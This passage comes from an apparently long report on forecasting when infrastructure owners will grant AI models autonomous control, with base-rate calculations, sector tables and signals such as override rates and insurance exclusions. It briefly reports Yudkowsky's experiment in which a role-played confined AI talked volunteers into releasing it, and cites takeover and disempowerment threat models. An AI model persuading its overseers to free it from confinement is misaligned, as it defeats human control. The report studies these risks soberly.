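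Earlier disputes partly support Jedlička. The pilots' union kept a third person in United's 737 cockpits for 13 years, but other airlines were flying similar jets with two. Resistance can delay the typical operator if it succeeds in many places, but it has to succeed everywhere to prevent a "yes" to the main question. Jedlička also expects political systems to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes it more likely that at least one country will go ahead early. Jedlička does not estimate how strong resistance would be, so forecasters need to make their own estimate.

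### The expectation that AI would stay offline

According to MIRI's essay, some early safety researchers thought that developers might not air-gap advanced AI models, but that surely nobody would be reckless enough to connect one to the open internet.

The essay doesn't name anyone who held this view, and the best-known published work proposed ways to confine AI but didn't predict that companies would use them. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested developing advanced AI inside sealed simulated worlds. Two years later Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed ways to confine an AI that only answered questions. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubted that confinement would work. In 2002 he played a confined AI in two text conversations and persuaded both volunteers, who had been confident they would refuse, to let it out.

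Developers never tested this, because they connected their models on purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and less than four months later announced plug-ins that let it browse the web and use other companies' services. As the essay describes, developers now routinely let models write and run code with little oversight, and businesses rush to connect models to their tools and databases, because doing so is useful.

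This is a failure of expectations, but it doesn't belong in the table of broken assurances, because no developer had promised to keep its models offline and nobody knows how many researchers expected them to stay offline. According to the essay, those researchers overestimated how far ordinary software engineers shared their sense of what was safe. Forecasters who consider AI control of a power grid reckless could easily make the same mistake about utility managers. The essay's prediction about infrastructure owners may contain the reverse mistake, since it is based largely on the habits of software companies, which can undo a bad update far more easily than a plant owner can.

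### Gartner's shutdown by 2028

On February 12, 2026, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country "by 2028". Gartner gave no probability and did not say how to judge whether the prediction had come true. The deadline could be the beginning or the end of 2028, and the shutdown could mean one power station for an hour or a whole country's grid for a day. The prediction covers AI in any "cyber-physical system", which includes robots and drones as well as industrial controls.

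Gartner's main example is a predictive model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. That would be a narrow model with level 4 or 5 authority, so the prediction could come true without any general AI model having control. It could also turn out false after dozens of utilities had given general models level 4 authority, if none of those utilities had a serious accident.

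Gartner has a commercial interest in attracting attention. Its announcement promotes a report for its clients and a series of security conferences, and recommends that companies install override switches, build detailed simulations of their systems and monitor their AI in real time. The advice is reasonable, but an alarming prediction helps sell it, and Gartner would lose little if the prediction turned out to be wrong. The prediction could be scored if it were restated, for example, as a claim that by December 31, 2028, an official investigation will have found that wrong settings in a machine-learning system cut off electricity or water to at least 100,000 people in a G20 country for at least an hour.

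### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In 2028 the United States and China open special economic zones where AI directs a rapid build-up of robot factories without the usual bureaucracy. This amounts to at least level 5 authority for very general models. But the scenario is about new factories and governments trying to win a race, and it doesn't describe how an existing utility would decide to grant control.

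The AI 2027 team did not intend every detail of the scenario as a prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By November 2025, according to Asterisk, the medians for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, two to four years later than their medians when the scenario came out.

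The team has also checked its predictions against events, which few forecasters in this field do. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 was about 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, or 75% to 84% averaged another way. If progress continued at 65% of that pace, the events the scenario places in 2028 would happen between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. Slower growth in computing power would delay them further. However, METR's measurements from late 2026 suggest progress has sped up since.

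The scenario also assumes that institutions will move quickly once AI is good enough. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, after which claims about what it can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens. Better AI could help a utility test an agent and document its safety, but it would do less to shorten a year-long regulatory review unless governments changed the rules, as they do in the scenario.

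In the joint statement, both sides, including the people who expect the fastest progress, agreed that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems. The *AI 2027* team added that this might make sense later, after rigorous proof that a system was safe. Both sides also said that AI might still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand high assurance. The agreement about current AIs is advice, and the claim about 2029 can't be proved wrong because it only says what might happen.

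### Neural networks in nuclear command

The closest public forecasting question with a published probability is probably about nuclear weapons. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported a project by the Institute for Security and Technology and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Experienced forecasters estimated how likely the United States and China each were to make an artificial neural network an essential component of their nuclear command systems by January 1, 2028. The median estimates were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

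These figures are weak evidence about control. Any neural network would count, however narrow, so one that removed noise from a signal would qualify even if older software checked its output and it had no authority over any weapon. A network that selected targets would also count, and its level of control could be anywhere from level 2 upward. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize another Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity", for a similar problem. It depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but a model could pass the exams without being able to replace professional workers.

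The nuclear question is more useful for how it handles secrecy. It resolves "yes" only if credible public reporting reveals the system by 2038, ten years after the deadline. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of using the technology and the public a 35% chance of finding out if it did, for a 21% chance of a "yes". For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about 11%. The forecaster therefore considered China more likely to use the technology but less likely to produce a "yes". A utility could also grant an agent authority without disclosing it, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of the grant and the chance of disclosure separately.

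Metaculus chose the forecasters from the most accurate 2% on its platform, which generally rewards accuracy more than drama. That incentive is weaker for a question that may not be resolved until 2038. The institute began by imagining worst-case scenarios, which affected the choice of questions more than the forecasters' probabilities. The forecasts date from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released, so they need updating before anyone uses them.

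| Forecast or argument | What would count as success | General models? | Authority level implied | Forecaster's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) | Safety-critical uses spread over decades; no numerical test | All AI, except military | Levels 1 to 3 at first, later 4 or 5 with monitoring | Academic reputation; a book planned for 2027 |
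| *Takeover Not Required* (MIRI) | Owners willingly let AI run important systems; no date | Yes | 5 or 6 | Persuading people to halt AI development |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) | People lose influence over economies and states; no date | Mostly | 5 or 6 | Drawing attention to a neglected risk |
| *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project) | Superintelligence, then AI-run factories in 2028; the team now expects later dates | Yes | At least 5 | Influence on policy; reputation for accuracy |
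| Shutdown by 2028 (Gartner) | Misconfigured AI shuts down infrastructure in a G20 country; size and exact deadline unclear | Not necessarily | 4 or 5 | Selling research, advice and conferences |
| Nuclear command (Wehsener and colleagues) | A neural network is an essential component by 2028, and the public learns of it by 2038 | Not necessarily | Any, or none | Accuracy scores; interest in diplomatic safeguards |

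## Calculating a forecast and revising it

A forecast can start from how often earlier assurances ended. It then has to allow for the number of operators, the ways AI differs from those cases, and new evidence. The starting counts in the illustrative calculation below come from real cases, but most of the later inputs are guesses that a forecaster should replace with better ones.

### Counting endings and years

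The yearly rate at which assurances end is r = n/T, where n is the number that have ended and T is the total number of years that all assurances have lasted, including those that still hold. If that rate stays constant, the chance that a given assurance ends within t years is P(t) = 1 − e^(−rt). For example, 5 endings in 120 years give a rate of 4.2% a year and a 19% chance over five years.

Only ten of the 17 rows in the two tables of past assurances have usable dates. The other seven must be left out, because adding a failure to n without adding its years to T would inflate the rate. Some start dates require a choice. The broad claim about Kudankulam failed one day after the officials' denial, but the plant had been supplying power since 2013, so six years is a fairer figure. The rule for Davis-Besse's safety systems gets 25 years, from the plant's opening in 1978 to the worm in 2003.

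| What the assurance ruled out | Dated cases, in years | n | T | Yearly rate | Within 5 years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link to outside networks | Boeing 747-400 (36, ended); Kudankulam as a whole (6, ended); its control system (6, holds) | 2 | 48 | 4.2% | 19% | 2–53% |
| Commands or harm from outside | Natanz (3, ended); Jeep (2, ended); Boeing 787 (9, holds); Davis-Besse safety systems (25, held) | 2 | 39 | 5.1% | 23% | 3–60% |
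| Automation taking over a person's job | United's third crew member (13, ended); air traffic controllers (45, holds); two pilots (45, holds) | 1 | 103 | 1.0% | 5% | 0.1–24% |
| All ten | | 5 | 190 | 2.6% | 12% | 4–26% |

The ranges come from a statistics handout, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, which lists the plausible limits of the true average for a given small count. For two events, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing both by 48 years gives 0.5% to 15% a year for outside links. With ranges this wide, the difference between the rates for links and for commands is not evidence that the true rates differ. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the ranges assume that the cases are a fair sample, and they are not.

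Five more assurances failed after an unknown number of years. If each had lasted ten years, the total would be 10 failures in 240 years, and the overall annual rate would rise from 2.6% to 4.2%.

The main question is about owners who choose to hand over authority. Only two of the five dated endings, the 747-400 and United's third crew member, were choices of that kind. Two endings in 190 years is about 1% a year, the same rate as for automation taking over a person's job. The rest of the illustration therefore starts from 1%.

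### From one operator to two hundred

Suppose that 200 operators each have an independent 1% chance per year of granting level 4 authority. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. At that rate, the first grant is more likely than not within about four months. It would take 69 years for half of the operators to grant that authority.

Real operators influence one another, which changes both figures. Suppose the 200 operators buy their software from five vendors, and an operator can grant authority only if its vendor offers the option. If each vendor has a 1% yearly chance of offering it, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 4.9%. But one vendor's decision could then allow 40 operators to grant authority at once. Shared vendors therefore delay the first case and shorten the time between the first case and the typical one.

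Shared rules, insurers and accidents have a similar effect on the first case. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be hostile everywhere, giving each operator a yearly chance of 0.01%, or favorable everywhere, giving each a chance of 1.99%. The average is still 1%, and the expected number of grants is still two a year. But the chance of at least one grant is 2% under hostile conditions and 98% under favorable ones, so the overall chance falls from 87% to 50%.

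A year without any grant would then lower the probability of favorable conditions from 50% to about 2%, provided that a grant would have become public. No case in electricity had been confirmed by December 2026, which is a good reason to doubt any calculation that treats hundreds of utilities as independent.

### Adjusting for three sectors

The illustration compares telecoms networks, electricity and the controls of commercial nuclear reactors. It excludes other equipment at nuclear plants because that equipment faces looser rules.

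| Input | Telecoms | Electricity | Reactor controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups of operators worldwide | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Starting rate for the first grant, at 1% per group | 20% a year | 20% a year | 5% a year |
| Adjustment for economic pressure | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Earliest possible grant | Now | Now | January 2030 |
| Adjustment for reliability, from January 2029 | × 2 | × 2 | × 1 |
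| Chance that a shared obstacle blocks the whole sector through 2035 | 10% (5–20%) | 20% (10–40%) | 50% (25–75%) |

The number of groups is a guess at how many decisions operators make separately, once shared vendors and regulators are taken into account.

Telecoms gets a higher rate for economic pressure because operators already plan to give agents authority and can often undo a bad configuration change with another command. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports that operators are deploying agents to analyze network data, identify faults and recommend actions. Letting them make and carry out decisions without people is a longer-term ambition. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, a vice president at the French operator Orange, expects agents to assist people first, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and finally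 coordinate work across the network. The third step would be level 4. Ensarguet wants operators to earn trust and prove business value at each step, so an operator could stay at the second step for years.

In electricity, the shortage of operators and the growth of batteries make AI control more likely, while customers' losses in a blackout and the rules on cloud services make it less likely. In the illustration, these effects are assumed to cancel out.

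Approval times matter most for reactors. In May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed Part 57, a licensing rule for very small reactors and other low-risk designs. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule would cut licensing to 6 to 12 months and support autonomous operation. Past reviews took much longer. The small-reactor company NuScale needed seven years, compared with the 1.5 years that an executive order now requires (Dave, 2026, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*). The commission is still working with its French and German counterparts on how to turn general principles for AI into regulatory practice. A date of January 2030 allows about three years for a final rule, a license and construction, which is optimistic.

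The reliability adjustment is based on the earlier extrapolation, in which agents would reach 99.9% success on eight-hour tasks between March 2029 and January 2031. Doubling the rate from 2029 assumes that some owners will respond to better agents before there is evidence of such reliability in control rooms.

Each fact should be counted only once. Reactors get no reliability adjustment because the wait until 2030 already includes time to prove that an agent works. They also get no reduction for the industry's caution, since the 1% starting rate comes mostly from aviation, which is similarly cautious. The lack of a licensing requirement in telecoms explains why a grant of control is possible now, so it can't also justify doubling the rate.

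### Probabilities for 2028, 2030 and 2035

The probability of a first grant by a given date is (1 − b)(1 − e^(−H)), where H is the sum of the yearly rates up to that date and b is the chance of a shared obstacle. For electricity by the end of 2030, two years at 20% and two at 40% give H = 1.2. The probability would be 70% without an obstacle, and a 20% chance of one lowers it to 56%. The low end of each range comes from halving the yearly rates and using the higher chance of an obstacle, and the high end comes from doubling the rates and using the lower chance.

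A forecast for the typical operator needs a different method, because at 1% a year half of the operators would still not have followed by 2090. Faster spread depends on vendors and on imitation. About 15 years after US airlines began flying jets with two pilots, two-person crews flew only about 42% of scheduled departures, but a software update can spread much faster. The illustration assumes a 50% chance that half of the telecoms operators in a named country eventually follow the first grant, and that this takes three to seven years if it happens. For electricity it assumes a 25% chance and six to twelve years. For reactors it assumes more than ten years.

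| Sector | Operator | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | First | 50% (26–76%) | 82% (56–94%) | 90% (77–95%) |
| Telecoms | Typical | Under 2% | Up to 26% | 13–47% |
| Electricity | First | 26% (11–50%) | 56% (27–82%) | 77% (48–90%) |
| Electricity | Typical | Under 2% | Under 2% | Up to 18% |
| Reactor controls | First | Under 2% | 2% (1–7%) | 13% (3–34%) |
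| Reactor controls | Typical | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The table shows "under 2%" where the calculation gives zero, because the delays are guesses too. A government could shorten them, for example, by ordering a whole industry to adopt AI control.

The main question covers any sector, so its probability must be at least as high as that for telecoms. If telecoms and electricity were independent, the chance of a grant in at least one of them by the end of 2028 would be 63%. If the same conditions drove both, it would be closer to 50%. Including water and cloud services would raise either figure.

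These are probabilities that an owner grants the authority. A "yes" also requires that the grant become public. If a telecoms company that grants it by 2028 has an 80% chance of disclosing it in time, the probability of a "yes" in that sector falls from 50% to 40%.

### A check based on years without a case

Another way to estimate when control will first be granted uses only the time that has passed without a grant, not the old assurances. The formula r = n/T fails here, because zero events give a rate of zero. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives an alternative from Pierre-Simon Laplace’s rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1).

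Utilities have had access to capable general models for about four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT. With S = 0 and T = 4, the chance of a first grant in electricity is 33% by the end of 2028, 50% by 2030 and 69% by 2035. The earlier method gave 26%, 56% and 77%.

The similarity is only mildly reassuring. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule overestimates the probability when the observation period is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* criticizes the original rule for giving the event a 50% chance in the first period, and recommends choosing a lower starting chance based on similar cases or common sense.

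Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a method in which the forecaster sets the first year's chance directly, along with a number of "virtual successes" that determines how quickly later years change the estimate. Suppose the first year's chance is 5%, with one virtual success. After four years without a grant of control, the chance for the next year is 1/(20 + 4), or about 4%. Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives 20% for the same year. Most of this difference comes from the forecaster's choice of starting point, because four years without a grant is too little evidence to decide between the two.

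### Revising the forecast

New evidence should change a forecast according to how much more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a first grant by some date at 20%, or odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). A battery company then issues a tender for an agent that may act without approval. If such a tender is three times as likely when a grant is coming as when one is not, the odds triple to 0.75, and the probability rises to 0.75/1.75, or 43%. The same tender would raise the 26% forecast for electricity by 2028 to 51%.

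The absence of an expected signal is also evidence. If the ratio of three came from a 30% chance of seeing a tender this year when a grant is coming and a 10% chance when it is not, a year without a tender multiplies the odds of a grant by 0.7/0.9. This lowers the forecast from 20% to 16%.

The ratios in the next table are guesses for the signals that point toward earlier control.

| Signal | Toward earlier control | Toward later control | Ratio |
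|---|---|---|---|
| License applications | A reactor owner asks to let a general model adjust power | A final rule limits autonomy to fixed logic | 5 |
| Procurement terms | A tender asks for an agent that may act without approval | A contract requires an approval step that the customer can't turn off | 3 |
| Insurers' wording | A policy names AI control and sets a price for it | Renewals exclude damage from generative AI | 2 |
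| Override rates | Operators reject few proposals and catch the errors that auditors insert | Operators still reject many proposals for good reasons | 2 |
| Audit trails | Vendors supply logs that can reconstruct every action | Utilities still can't explain what an agent did | 1.5 |
| Public funding | Money for tests on live equipment | Money only for advice and planning | 1.2 |

License applications and tenders deserve the most weight because an owner has to spend money and state what the agent may do. Public funding deserves little weight. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI that supports grid operators in real time, which is level 2. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes work at national laboratories on automating reactor control. That work is closer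 to the event being forecast, but a laboratory project can run for years without leading to a license application.

Audit trails matter in telecoms as well as in electricity. Pearce points out that network operators can't safely give an agent more autonomy unless they can prove that it stayed within its limits. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Such audits by regulators may slow some grants of control, but they also make the public more likely to learn that control has been granted.

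### Reading override rates

Few control rooms publish how often their operators reject an AI's advice, but *Enline* (2026), a case study from the European electricity industry association Eurelectric, reports that operators accept 70% to 85% of a language model's recommendations. The model chooses which grid studies to run and then recommends actions to the operator, who keeps final authority. The product takes about 12 months to go from kickoff to full rollout, including a period of shadow operation and a pilot.

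An operator who rejects at least one recommendation in seven has a good reason to keep the approval step, so this evidence suggests that AI models will be granted control later. But the case study doesn't explain the rejections. Some of the rejected recommendations may have been wrong, and others reasonable but unnecessary. The figures also probably come from the vendor, which has little reason to publish its worst results.

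Britain's grid operator, NESO, publishes a longer series that can serve as a rough stand-in. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as a case where the control room pays for one action when a cheaper one was available. The overall rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December, according to Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the rate for batteries fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026.

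A skip differs from an override because engineers often pass over the cheapest battery for a sound reason, such as a full transmission line. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) proposed a target skip rate of 30% for June 2026 and put the lowest achievable rate at about 21%. Override rates may also have a minimum above zero, so operators may never accept every proposal. Some owners grant authority at 90% acceptance, and a forecaster who expects them to wait for 100% could predict the grant too late.

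NESO's experience also shows that operators can end up reviewing fewer individual commands even without an AI agent. Its control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds. For batteries and other small units, its software can send hundreds of instructions with one central command. That software is an optimizer, so the change to watch for is a general model choosing its targets without approval.

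Another useful measure is the time people spend on each approval. The California grid operator CAISO receives about 700 new requests a day to take generators and power lines out of service, and reviewing them takes around 40 hours of staff time, or about 3.4 minutes each. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes agents that now analyze more than 500 of the next day's requests each night in under eight minutes. Human reviewers still decide, and Khuhro, whose company built the system with CAISO, presents this as a feature. If review time later fell to a few seconds per request, that would suggest people were approving requests without really checking them, and CAISO would then have less reason to keep human approval.

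### Reading insurers' wording

Insurers' exclusions for generative AI are easy to misread. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), a standard form, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including text and code. This clearly covers a language model that runs pumps, but it is debatable whether it covers a learned controller that only sets valves. The form modifies cover for products and completed work, so it mainly affects vendors and contractors. Losing this cover would give them another reason to require approval by default.

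Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use forms that exclude AI risks. But in July 2026, an executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought that some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. An insurer's request for permission is therefore weak evidence about whether a utility is covered for AI risks. The utility's policy renewal is much better evidence because it shows whether the owner has cover.

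Some British insurers are moving toward policies that explicitly cover AI, while American ones remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. If that difference lasts, it slightly raises the probability that AI will first be granted control in Britain rather than the United States. A policy specifically covering AI control of pumps or breakers would be stronger evidence, because the insurer would have had to estimate how often the AI would cause damage.

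### Common errors

The most common mistake is probably confusing use with authority, as when a forecast cites the number of control rooms that have AI without giving an authority level. For example, slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) cite Gartner's prediction that 40% of power and utility control rooms will have adopted AI by 2027. The same slides present a design with a "human in the lead for assessment and decision making", which is level 2. Gartner's prediction could come true even if no AI is granted level 4 authority.

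Counting the same evidence more than once makes a forecast jump after a burst of news. A press release, a trade article and a conference talk about the same tender are one piece of evidence. If that evidence triples the odds, a forecast of 20% should rise to 43%. A forecaster who tripled the odds for each of the three reports would reach 87%.

A forecaster who assumes too much independence between operators will calculate a probability close to 100% that a first operator will grant control in the coming year, and will have done the same last year. If these forecasts keep failing, that is a sign that operators share an obstacle the calculation leaves out.

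Some forecasts extend a constant rate too far. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a constant yearly chance is reasonable only over very short periods. This is a fair criticism of using aviation's record to predict 2035, because agents may be far more reliable by then. A forecast makes this error if its figure for 2035 follows mechanically from its figure for 2028. The illustration changes the rate in 2029, which is only a crude correction.

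Forecasters also forget to lower a probability as its deadline approaches. If 2027 ends without a grant in electricity, and a grant would have become known, the illustration's 26% for the end of 2028 should fall to about 14%. A forecaster who stays at 26% all year is implying that new evidence, which they haven't reported, has made a grant likely enough to offset the time that has passed.

Finally, a forecaster may change the definition after seeing the result. Someone who gave a low probability might count a 60-second countdown as human approval, while someone who gave a high one might count an optimizer as a general model. Writing down in advance how a few borderline cases would resolve makes such changes easy to spot.
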